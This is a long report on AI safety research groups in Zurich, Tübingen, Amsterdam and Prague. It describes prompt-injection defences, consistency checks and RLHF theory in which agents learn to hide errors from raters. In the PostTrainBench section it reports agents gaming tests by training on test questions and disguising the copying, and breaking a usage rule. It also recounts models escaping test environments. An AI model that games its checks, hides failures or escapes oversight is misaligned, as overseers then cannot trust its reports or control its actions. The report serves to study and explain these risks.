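| An event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent | 52.6 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Quantities such as sporting records move in one direction | 42.0 | 16.0 | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 | 68.6 |

GPT-4 was better than its predecessor on every rule, but the instruction that nearly eliminated one kind of contradiction had no effect on the others. If that holds generally, a developer cannot make a model coherent by training it on a handful of checks. In 78 of 1,560 cases in a separate test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5 refused a suspect bail and then granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

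Contradictions turn out to say something about accuracy as well. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured them by the profit that a clever gambler could guarantee by betting against the model. If it gives an event probability p and the opposite event probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

When p and q add up to 1, the profit is zero. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 it is about 0.01, which the team took as the threshold for failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed this check on 58 per cent of questions from forecasting sites.

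Among the models the team tested, those that contradicted themselves less on conditional probabilities also made better forecasts on the same set of questions, with a correlation of 0.92. Part of this correlation exists because better models are better at both. Some other consistency checks, including the one on opposite events, were much less informative. The team also built a forecaster that removed its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it had corrected for, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably improve. The team has published 3,000 further checks on questions that nobody can settle until 2028.

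### Money and neighbours

The group's funders have different concerns. The research arm of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, supported Debenedetti's work on AgentDojo, and the Swiss National Science Foundation paid for Jie Zhang's. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university researchers working on existential risk, paid for part of the 2024 forecasting study. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy, lists Florian Tramèr under its "Science of Trustworthy AI" programme, which it has also listed as "AI Safety Science".

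Elsewhere at ETH, Vechev and colleagues worked with INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, and the company LatticeFlow AI on COMPL-AI, which they released in October 2024. It translates the AI Act's general requirements into tests that a language model can pass or fail. The twelve models they examined had shortcomings in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. COMPL-AI appeared nine months before the Code of Practice, so a good score on its first version is weak evidence that a company complies with the Code.

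ETH also helped to build Apertus, a language model released in September 2025 with open weights and training code. Its partners were EPFL, its sister university in Lausanne, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under the AI Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk. The developers excluded text from websites that don't let AI companies use it, filtered out toxic material and personal data, and used a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat texts word for word.

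Those measures deal mainly with privacy, copyright and offensive content. They offer less protection against deliberate misuse, because anyone can retrain an open model. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on why language model security is progressing so slowly, counts safeguards that survive retraining among the hard problems.

Google has a large engineering centre in Zurich, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices there, so ETH graduates can join a frontier developer without leaving the city. Javier Rando went from Tramèr's group to Anthropic. Moves like this bring security researchers' habits into the companies but leave fewer people outside who can check the companies' claims.

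### Does security work bear on loss of control?

People who work on AI safety disagree about how relevant this research is to loss of control. Sceptics point out that a company could eliminate prompt injection and still have an alignment problem. In a prompt injection, a human writes the hidden instructions and the agent mistakes them for legitimate ones, whereas loss of control involves a system that pursues its own aims without any attacker. CaMeL relies on the privileged model to turn the user's request into a plan that faithfully carries it out, so a privileged model with other aims would be inside the trusted part of the system.

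An advantage of CaMeL is that its interpreter checks actions against the policy regardless of why the model proposed them. A policy that stops a planner from sending private files to a stranger when an attacker has deceived it would also stop a planner that tried to do so on its own. But this works only for actions that somebody thought to forbid, and a very capable model might find harmful actions that the policy allows.

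The group's approach to testing carries over more easily. Bengio and colleagues describe the problem of a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. Such a model would resemble an adaptive attacker, and a fixed set of test questions would reveal little about it.

Consistency checks have the most direct connection to AI safety. Fluri and colleagues relate them to "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems whose answers people cannot verify. They suggest that the checks might expose a model that lies, assuming it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. A capable model might still lie consistently. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass the checks could learn to do so without becoming more accurate.

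Rando and colleagues, including Tramèr, are pessimistic even about ordinary security. They accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but see barely any improvement in the worst case. The worst case matters most for security because a criminal can keep trying until something works. Whether it matters as much for loss of control depends on how a misaligned model would behave. If its failures were like accidents, better average behaviour would be real progress, but if it searched for gaps in its own safeguards, it would have to be treated as an attacker.

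## Tübingen: safety groups inside a large machine learning centre

Tübingen, a university town south of Stuttgart, has three research groups that work on AI safety. One of them, led by Sahar Abdelnabi, has its roots in computer security, as does Florian Tramèr's group in Zurich. Abdelnabi co-wrote the 2023 paper that first described indirect prompt injection, the type of attack AgentDojo simulates. Tramèr was an external reviewer of her doctoral thesis. According to Abdelnabi, the bodies that have taken up the work include Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the American standards agency NIST.

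### A private endowment for machine learning

The groups exist because a foundation and a state government wanted to attract machine learning researchers of all kinds. Tübingen already had the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a publicly funded centre for basic research, when scientists, companies and politicians founded Cyber Valley in 2016 to promote AI research in Baden-Württemberg. By June 2024 the state had put more than €370 million into the programme, according to idw (2024), a German science news service.

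The private money came from the Hector Foundation, which supports research and education. ELLIS (2020), a European network of machine learning laboratories, announced in December 2020 that the foundation would pay up to €100 million over ten years for research fellowships in Tübingen. In 2022 the foundation agreed to fund an institute with that sum, and the state added €25 million. Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead* promised the institute's researchers "the greatest possible freedom".

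The ELLIS Institute Tübingen started on 30 June 2023, and its first four group leaders arrived that autumn. It planned to recruit up to 15. If the foundation's money were split evenly among 15 groups, each would get about €670,000 a year, enough for a young researcher to build a team without first winning several grants.

Safety is a small part of the work in Tübingen, as the title of the Tübingen AI Center's *Our team consists of 25 research groups with more than 300 scientists* suggests. But a large centre gives safety researchers many possible collaborators. Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen, who leads none of the three safety groups, is an author of both studies described below. The centre also trains researchers who go on to work elsewhere. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, did his doctoral research there before founding Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden aims.

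### Three group leaders

Jonas Geiping came to Tübingen in October 2023, after posts at the universities of Maryland, Siegen and Münster. His group studies safety and efficiency. Its safety research includes how attackers manipulate models by tampering with their training data or by "jailbreaking" them with prompts that get round their safeguards.

Maksym Andriushchenko started the AI Safety and Alignment group in September 2025, and Abdelnabi followed a month later, according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. Andriushchenko earned his doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne, partly on an Open Philanthropy fellowship, and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. He led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Foresight Institute's *Maksym Andriushchenko* lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the users of benchmarks he co-wrote.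 He now prioritises the risks of automating AI research, according to *Maksym Andriushchenko*, his profile at MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors. Schmidt Sciences lists him under the same programme as Tramèr.

Abdelnabi earned her doctorate at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken and then worked at Microsoft. Her Tübingen group, COMPASS, studies how to make AI agents safe and steerable, including when several work together. The group is probably still small, since she told applicants in *Work with Sahar Abdelnabi* that she expected to take only one or two students.

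The three leaders taught a master's course on AI safety together in summer 2026, and they share a grant from the British government. The grant, part of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, pays five researchers to work full time for two years. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*, they will study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. They plan to publish measurement tools, models built to show this ability, and ways to reduce it. Abdelnabi had already co-written a 2025 paper on controlling test awareness in reasoning models.

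### When models make the same mistakes

Language models produce far more output than people can check, so developers often use another model to grade it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the grader and the graded model tend to make the same mistakes. Geiping advised on all the experiments.

The team first needed a way to measure how alike two models are. Counting identical answers is misleading, because two very accurate models will mostly agree simply by being right. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

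CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On a multiple-choice question, a model gives each option a probability. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of a and b, and each question has n options, then

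chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) ÷ (n − 1).

A CAPA of zero means that the models are no more alike than their accuracy predicts. In this example with invented numbers, two pairs of models answer four-option questions, always with full confidence. Both pairs agree on 88 per cent of answers, but the less accurate pair is much more alike by this measure.

| | Both models 90% accurate | Both models 50% accurate |
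|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 81.3% | 33.3% |
| CAPA | 0.36 | 0.82 |

An older measure, error consistency, also corrects for accuracy but counts any two wrong answers as agreement, so two models that were always wrong but never gave the same wrong answer would look identical. CAPA treats their different answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues tested the graders on 8,707 hard questions from 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list, which gave its true accuracy, and once in its own words. Nine other models then marked the free answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. All nine gave better marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the correlation reflected real accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the team corrected for it.

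For example, when a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family graded the answers, a small Qwen model scored 71 per cent and a large Llama model 67 per cent. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. The bias also extended to similar models outside the grader's own family, so using a grader from another company is not enough to make the marks fair.

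Differences between models were also useful in training. In 180 runs, the team trained larger "student" models on answers from smaller models that specialised in the task. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above their teachers' 79.2. They improved most on tasks where teacher and student had made different mistakes, presumably because the teacher's answers then contained information that the student lacked.

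The most important finding for safety, from a comparison of 130 models, was that more capable models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, AI graders will become more likely to miss the same errors as people come to rely on them more. A panel of several models would then offer less protection than its size suggests.

The study shows only correlations. Testing cause and effect would require making a model less similar to others without damaging its abilities, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The study also applied CAPA only to multiple-choice questions, while most people use models to write text. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed. Goel and colleagues recommend backing up AI graders with formal checks such as the Zurich group's consistency tests.

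### Agents that train other models

A newly built language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Companies turn this "base" model into a product through post-training, which includes further training on example answers and human feedback. If AI agents could do post-training on their own, models could help build their successors with few people overseeing the work.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026; contact author Andriushchenko) tests how close agents are to that point. An agent receives one of four small base models, one of seven tests, internet access and ten hours on a single advanced chip. It may train the model by any method, but not train on the test questions, tamper with the scoring or submit a different model. Another language model checks for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets only the untrained model's score.

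The overall score compares the agents' work with that of the companies' own engineers. Each test has a weight of

1 ÷ (official model's score − base model's score).

The official models gain 83.5 points over the base models on function calling (requesting actions from software in the correct format), but only 27.5 on competition mathematics, so a point in mathematics counts three times as much as one in function calling. With this weighting, the overall score also shows the average share of the gap between base and official models that an agent closes across the seven tests.

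Later researchers have raised the scores a good deal. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), a team from Alibaba and several Chinese institutions gave an agent a library of over 300 research papers and had it change one part of the training at a time to see what helped. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in an ordinary coding tool and 39.0 with these additions.

| What produced the score | Score | Share of the gap closed |
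|---|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5 | 0% |
| Base models given a few worked examples, untrained | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by November 2026 | 36.2 | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer, November 2026 | 39.0 | 72% |
| Companies' official models | 51.1 | 100% |

The March result was less impressive than it looked, because giving the base models a few worked examples, with no training, produced two thirds of the gain that Opus 4.6 achieved. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily, since much of the early gain comes from teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers. They expected getting close to 50 to be harder. The November scores are above the range they expected to be easy.

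By March, agents had already beaten the companies at preparing models for function calling. One agent raised a Google model's score to 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. The comparison favours the agent, because it had to prepare the model for only one test, while Google had to make it good at many things.

The agents' behaviour was more worrying than their scores. The checker found 23 cases of agents using test material in training. One loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times so that its model would memorise them. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 failed to train its model, so it submitted the official version instead and disclosed this in a code comment.

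Another agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted early in a session that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failures, it did so anyway. The team thinks the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see. That would be a memory failure, which better software could fix, but it is harder to explain the renaming of copied functions that way.

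Rank and colleagues' results give only weak support for the link they see between ability and rule-breaking. Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations, so how developers train a model may matter as much as how capable it is. The count is also uncertain because the judge was a language model, which might overlook the tricks that similar models use.

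Most of the benchmark's known users want to raise the scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems built for this purpose and adds a method for teaching models to do post-training better. The "RSI" in its title stands for recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building better AI that Andriushchenko's group worries about. Publishing a benchmark for a dangerous ability lets outsiders follow its progress, but it also gives developers a target. Rank and colleagues propose to test next whether agents obey safety rules while training models, for instance when someone asks them to build in a hidden fault. A high score on that test would be less useful to someone trying to speed up AI development.

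### Other German groups

Safety research elsewhere in Germany is spread over several cities. CISPA in Saarbrücken approaches it from computer security and produced the 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection. At TU Darmstadt, Kristian Kersting combines neural networks with explicit rules, and Anne Lauscher at the University of Hamburg studies how to make models trustworthy in use. Florian Mai leads a group on alignment at the University of Bonn. Thilo Hagendorff's group in Stuttgart studies deception by AI agents and test awareness, with money from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to the University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026). The group's project, which the state of Baden-Württemberg also funds, runs from January 2023 to December 2026, compared with ten years for the Hector funding.

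### A disagreement about where models are heading

Geiping, Kersting and Lauscher answered journalists' questions on 25 August 2026, at a briefing transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). Much of the discussion concerned incidents that summer in which models had left their test environments, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

Geiping attributed the incidents partly to the models' growing abilities. He said models from half a year earlier could work on a task for only a few hours, while the newer ones could search for weaknesses for days or weeks. Lauscher thought the risk comes from what people connect a model to and ask it to do, not from its ability in itself, and that nobody would have given an early language model a hacking exercise. Kersting questioned whether anyone had measured a rise in risk.

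Kersting also objected to talk of models "breaking out", because companies had turned their safeguards far down for many of these tests. If a car in a crash test went through the wall and hit a spectator, he said, people would ask about the safety precautions and not marvel at the car. The comparison is a fair criticism of the companies, but it does not address Geiping's point that precautions adequate for earlier models had become inadequate. Half a year earlier, he said, nobody had expected a model to escape from such a test environment, so OpenAI had perhaps bought a cheaper environment than it should have.

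They disagreed most sharply over Geiping's description of the models as "motivated" to solve their tasks. Kersting replied that motivation implies self-interest and a degree of self-awareness, which nobody has shown. Geiping thought the choice of word mattered little, because a model with a task can pursue intermediate goals, such as getting onto the internet, that help it to finish. The PostTrainBench results support him on this point, since agents broke rules to get better scores although nobody had told them to, and explaining this behaviour doesn't require assuming self-awareness.

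They also disagreed on whether developers can build rules into a model. Geiping said a neural network learns from examples, and developers can only hope that the behaviour carries over to new situations. Kersting answered that his group already uses written rules to filter training data and to steer a network's internal activity. Lauscher said such methods work to some extent but are brittle and can have side effects. She gave the example of emergent misalignment, which the Center on Long-Term Risk helped to discover.

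Geiping's example of loss of control was a model that copies itself onto a rented server, where its developer loses track of it. He called this hypothetical for now, but a question for the coming year, and stressed that none of the recent incidents had caused damage. Lauscher expected models to become much more autonomous because companies expect to profit from it. Kersting was more worried that Germany would discuss only the risks and fall behind, and he wanted more small, specialised models that companies could run locally.

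They agreed more about testing. Lauscher warned that the public knew about the incidents mainly from the companies involved, which also gained publicity from them, and called for more independent tests. Kersting, the least alarmed of the three, urged Germany to set up its own safety institute, six days before the government announced that DE-AISI existed.

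## The University of Amsterdam: when learning from human feedback fails

Leon Lang, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam from 2020 to 2025, studied what can go wrong when AI models learn from human feedback. His work is mostly mathematical. He and several co-authors proved that the usual method for teaching a model what people want can teach it the wrong thing, even with unlimited data.

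### How people's ratings train a model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers ask people to compare answers instead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all used it or a close variant. In its simple form it has three steps:

1. The model attempts a task twice, and a human rater picks the better attempt.
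2. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any attempt.
3. The developer trains the first model to get high scores.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the score a proxy, because raters in a controlled setting may not want the same things as the people who use the product.

To get from choices to scores, developers assume that a rater usually, but not always, picks the attempt with the higher return. The return is the total value, to the rater, of everything that happened. If attempts A and B have returns G(A) and G(B), then

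probability that the rater picks A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B)))).

A more consistent rater has a higher β. With β = 1, an attempt that is one point better wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that is three points better wins 95 per cent.

If the rater sees everything, unlimited comparisons are enough to work out the return of every attempt, except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. On these assumptions, RLHF would in principle produce exactly the agent the rater wants.

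### What the rater cannot see

Raters seldom see everything an AI system sees and does. An agent may read web pages that its user never opens, or run commands that leave thousands of lines of logs. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what a model learns from RLHF when raters see only part of what happened.

Call the full history of what happened s, and the part that the rater sees O(s). The rater considers the various histories s′ that might lie behind it and gives each a probability, B(s′ | O(s)). The return that the rater believes occurred is then

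believed return of s = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

added up over all possible histories s′. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they were about true returns, so it trains the agent to maximise the believed return.

In one of the team's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. The agent can log error messages or suppress them. The returns below are the team's, with a penalty of one point for hiding a failure. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If it fails and the agent hides the error, the log shows only that the drivers were installed. The rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely estimates the return at −2, the average of the two.

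| | Agent logs errors | Agent hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Return if the installation works | 11 | 11 |
| True return if it fails | −4 | −5 |
| Believed return if it fails | −4 | −2 |
| True average | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Believed average | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The rater would be better off with the agent that logs its errors, but RLHF selects the one that hides them. RLHF would select the first agent only if the rater were more than 83 per cent sure that a log showing no errors meant a failure had been hidden.

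RLHF can also fail when the rater is too suspicious. Suppose the installation works only 10 per cent of the time, and the rater is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. But the log would look the same if the agent had hidden a failure, so the rater believes the return was −4.4. Trying the installation with full logging has an average return of −2.5, and the rater can see that. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, so that the rater doesn't suspect it of hiding anything.

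### Two failures and a theorem

Lang and colleagues call the first failure "deceptive inflation". On average, the trained policy (the agent's rule for choosing what to do) makes the rater overestimate the return by more than the truly best policy would, and the rater believes its return is higher. In the second failure, "overjustification", the trained policy makes the rater underestimate the return by less on average than the best policy would, but the true return is lower. The team compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in great detail. The supervisor learns more about that work, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

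Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It compares a policy that is best for the rater but not by RLHF's measure with one that is best by RLHF's measure but not for the rater. Relative to the first policy, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The reason is short. For any policy,

average believed return − average true return = average overestimate − average underestimate.

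The RLHF policy has a higher believed return than the best policy but a lower true return, so its believed return minus its true return is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the RLHF policy must lead to more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

The argument is so short that the result clearly depends heavily on the definitions. The theorem covers every way RLHF can go wrong under partial observation, but it doesn't establish how often failures occur or how much harm they cause. Estimating those requires knowing what raters believe. The definition of "deceptive" only concerns false beliefs that help the agent score well, so the word doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive.

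Lang and colleagues' theorem also assumes a rater who weighs up every possible history and computes an average. They accept that people don't do this, and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines a factor they left out, which is what people believe about an agent's abilities. In a human study, changing those beliefs changed people's preferences. Someone who overrates an agent may approve a risky route that only a more skilful agent could follow safely.

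Other researchers have seen the first failure in practice. In 2017 a simulated robot hand at OpenAI was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes got good ratings for placing itself between the ball and the camera. In 2024 another team found that RLHF made language models better at convincing people with little time that wrong answers were right. Lang's own experiments are less informative about real systems, because they used a simulated rater and tiny tasks. In the CUDA example, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted, and in a second example the prediction was wrong in only four cases.

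### Working out what the rater believed

If developers knew the rater's beliefs, they could correct for them. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, though the team attributed one of those successes to luck.

Even knowing the rater's beliefs exactly may not be enough. Suppose two histories produce the same log and the rater thinks them equally likely. If one were worth 10 points more and the other 10 points less, the rater would make the same choices, so feedback could not settle which values are right. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The rater's choices are therefore compatible with a reward model that gives an enormous bonus for succeeding with the messages off, and an agent trained on that model would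 switch them off every time. The team proved that where no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the returns.

Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every history of a complicated task, however. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replaced histories with features, which are the general properties a person cares about, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. They assume that

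true return = Σ (extent to which a feature occurred) × (its value)

believed return = Σ (extent to which the rater thinks it occurred) × (its value).

A developer who knows what the rater thought can use the second formula to find the values and then put them into the first. Suppose a rater is 90 per cent sure that the robot hand has grasped the ball and gives it 0.9 points. The developer can then work out that a grasp is worth 1 point. The hand was only hovering in front of the ball, so its true return is 0, but ordinary RLHF would have rewarded it with 0.9.

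The method works without ambiguity if the rater's beliefs about the available examples vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. In particular, the rater must notice each kind of problem sometimes, but not every time, which is a much weaker requirement than never being fooled. The method still fails for problems that people can't recognise at all, and those may be the most important ones with very capable systems.

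Assumptions about what people value can remove some of the ambiguity. Lang and Forré give the example of a hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid, which the rater sees only from below. Feedback alone can't rule out a reward model that adds a point for pressing in one position and deducts a point in its mirror image, because the two positions look identical from below. Developers can rule it out if they can assume that people don't care whether the scene is mirrored.

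The proposal still needs a list of the rater's features, which nobody has. Lang and Forré suggest getting them from a capable AI model, because such models seem to represent many human concepts internally in a simple form. A second version of the model would stand in for the rater, perhaps the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or a copy from earlier in training with more human blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they did not test it. A model can imitate a person's answers while still representing the correct ones internally, in which case the second version would be useless as a record of the person's mistakes.

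### A reward model that passes its test and still fails

Even if raters see everything and judge it correctly, the reward model might still mislead the agent, because it learns from one set of outputs and then has to score another. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), by Lukas Fluri (who had worked on consistency checks in Zurich), Lang, Forré and three others, is about this problem. As Lang and Forré summarise the result, training the agent changes which outputs occur, so a reward model that seemed accurate beforehand can lead to high "regret", the shortfall from the best possible policy.

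In an invented example, 999 of every 1,000 training outputs are ordinary ones worth 1 point each, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other output is harmful and worth −10, but the reward model gives it 5. The average error is 15 ÷ 1,000 = 0.015 points, so the reward model looks very accurate. Yet an agent trained to maximise the score will produce the harmful output every time, and that output is worth 11 points less than an ordinary one.

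This requires outputs that are rare in the training data, that the reward model scores far too high and that the agent can find. If every possible output makes up at least a share d of the training data and the average error is ε, the error on any single output is at most ε ÷ d, and the regret is at most twice that. A small enough average error would therefore guarantee a good policy. But the rarer the rarest output is, the smaller the average error has to be, and most of the texts that a language model could write never appear in its training data.

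Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the original model. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each output by an exponential factor that grows with its score:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score ÷ k),

where a larger k means a stronger penalty. In the example, the harmful output starts with a probability of 0.1 per cent. With k = 1 it rises to about 5 per cent, which already cuts the average true return from 0.99 to 0.43. With k = 0.5 it rises to 75 per cent. A very strong penalty would prevent this, but would also keep the agent from learning much.

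The result concerns what can happen, and doesn't establish how often real reward models contain errors of this kind or whether agents find them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by a different team, argues that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data if the reward model is too simple to capture what people want. Such a model can only approximate those preferences, and an approximation that suits the outputs it was trained on may not suit the ones the agent produces later. The team proposes correcting the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes.

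### One student and an American funder

Lang came to AI safety through student activities. According to Lang's CV, Lang ran a reading group at the University of Amsterdam from 2018 to 2020, where about ten students met each month to discuss technical papers. Lang also attended a summer school on AI alignment in Prague in 2019. Lang's doctorate, begun in 2020, was originally about abstract information theory. In September 2023 Open Philanthropy granted Lang more than $76,000 to change its subject to AI safety.

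Lang did much of the training abroad, spending several months at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley in 2023 and visiting a safety laboratory in Cambridge, England, in early 2024. All five of Lang's co-authors on the partial observability paper were at Berkeley, and one, Davis Foote, proved the theorem on the two failures. Lang proved the results about what feedback can and can't reveal. In a post also titled *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang presented the theorem as a rigorous contribution to a largely philosophical debate about deceptive AI.

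The 2025 paper was more Amsterdam's own work, but it depended on Lang, who had the ideas, derived all the theoretical results and wrote the text. Forré gave general guidance. The acknowledgements in both papers include Open Philanthropy but no Dutch funder. Lang has since finished the doctorate and become head of curriculum development at Iliad, which runs the Iliad Intensive training course.

Papers on deceptive agents still cite the partial observability paper, including *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026). Government testers have made more substantial use of AgentDojo. Lang's results are harder to adopt directly. Developers can learn from them that raters should see more of what an agent does, but they would still have to find out what their own raters believe.

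### Safety research elsewhere in the Netherlands

Other Dutch work on alignment also depends heavily on students and individual supervisors. At the Vrije Universiteit, Amsterdam's other large university, Leon Eshuijs is doing a doctorate on reinforcement learning for language and studies how models work internally. Eshuijs belongs to a computational linguistics laboratory and the Hybrid Intelligence Center, neither of which specialises in safety. AI Safety Amsterdam tries to match students with supervisors through its *Research Hub*, which lists Eshuijs as the only supervisor and has one project in progress.

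The student groups have begun to organise nationally. Safe AI Netherlands has chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. Its director, Alexander Müller, a master's student in Groningen, says more than 100 students have attended its introductory course over at least nine rounds. Its research programme has four experienced supervisors. Müller co-wrote EU-Agent-Bench (2025), which measures how often AI agents break EU law. A European group has an obvious advantage on this topic, and Dutch officials may be easier to interest in it than in proofs about reward models.

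Established academics have been harder to reach. At their first national forum on AI safety, groups close to effective altruism made a strategy for engaging such academics one of their four priorities, according to *Dutch AI safety coordination forum an experiment*. Many of them already have other concerns about AI. In 2026, VU Amsterdam publicised a call by Dutch experts for an independent national AI council to advise on AI's opportunities and risks and defend public values, democratic oversight and digital sovereignty. Its members would come from education, research and civil society, and individual companies would get no seats. Utrecht University has opened an AI laboratory for cybersecurity with the city's university of applied sciences, but the laboratory is meant to use AI to protect digital infrastructure rather than to make AI itself safe.

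The Dutch government has started funding AI safety, though not specifically alignment research at universities. On 17 September 2026, Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten wanted the country to have an AI safety institute, as other European countries do. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reported that the Netherlands planned to discuss stricter international rules with like-minded countries. Seven weeks later, the digital economy minister, Willemijn Aerdts, sent parliament a 28-page letter on AI. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes the letter's aims as using AI's benefits, limiting reliance on foreign powers and strengthening national security.

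The government's plan provides €120 million to be split among safety, AI infrastructure and support for small and medium-sized businesses, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). A Dutch institute could give people with Lang's training a reason to stay in the country. But institutes of this kind mainly test models and advise ministers, so researchers doing theoretical work like Lang's would probably still need a university post or a private grant.

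## Charles University in Prague: systems of many humans and AIs

The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague studies how many AI agents, people, companies and states interact, whereas Leon Lang's theorems describe one agent and one person who rates it. The group's best-known work is an argument that humanity could lose control of its future even if each AI system does the job its owner gave it.

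### A physicist's research group

Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak started the group in 2022. Kulveit has a doctorate in physics from Charles University and was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on alignment and existential risk. According to MATS's *Jan Kulveit*, he also co-founded a project that modelled the Covid pandemic and advised several governments, including the Czech one. In the podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he told Daniel Filan that researchers would have a better chance of aligning AI if they had something like a physics of intelligent systems instead of rules of thumb.

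The group belongs to the university's Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute whose staff include physicists, evolutionary biologists and anthropologists. The founders wanted to work near critics from other disciplines and to take on doctoral students without harming their academic careers. A non-profit runs alongside the group so that the group can pay competitive salaries. The founders announced that they were "fully funded" but did not name the funder. The centre's page *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists six contributors, with Kulveit as coordinator.

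### A problem at every boundary

Most alignment research is about the boundary between a developer and a model. In its founding announcement, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group called this boundary one "alignment interface" among many, which exist wherever two systems with different goals meet, such as a company and a state. Researchers usually work on one interface and assume that the others are separate problems or that the first well-aligned AI will solve them.

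The group expects the problems to interact. Suppose a company builds a very persuasive model that does exactly what the company asks. The company has aligned the model, but if it uses the model to talk ministers out of regulation, the state's problem of aligning the company gets worse.

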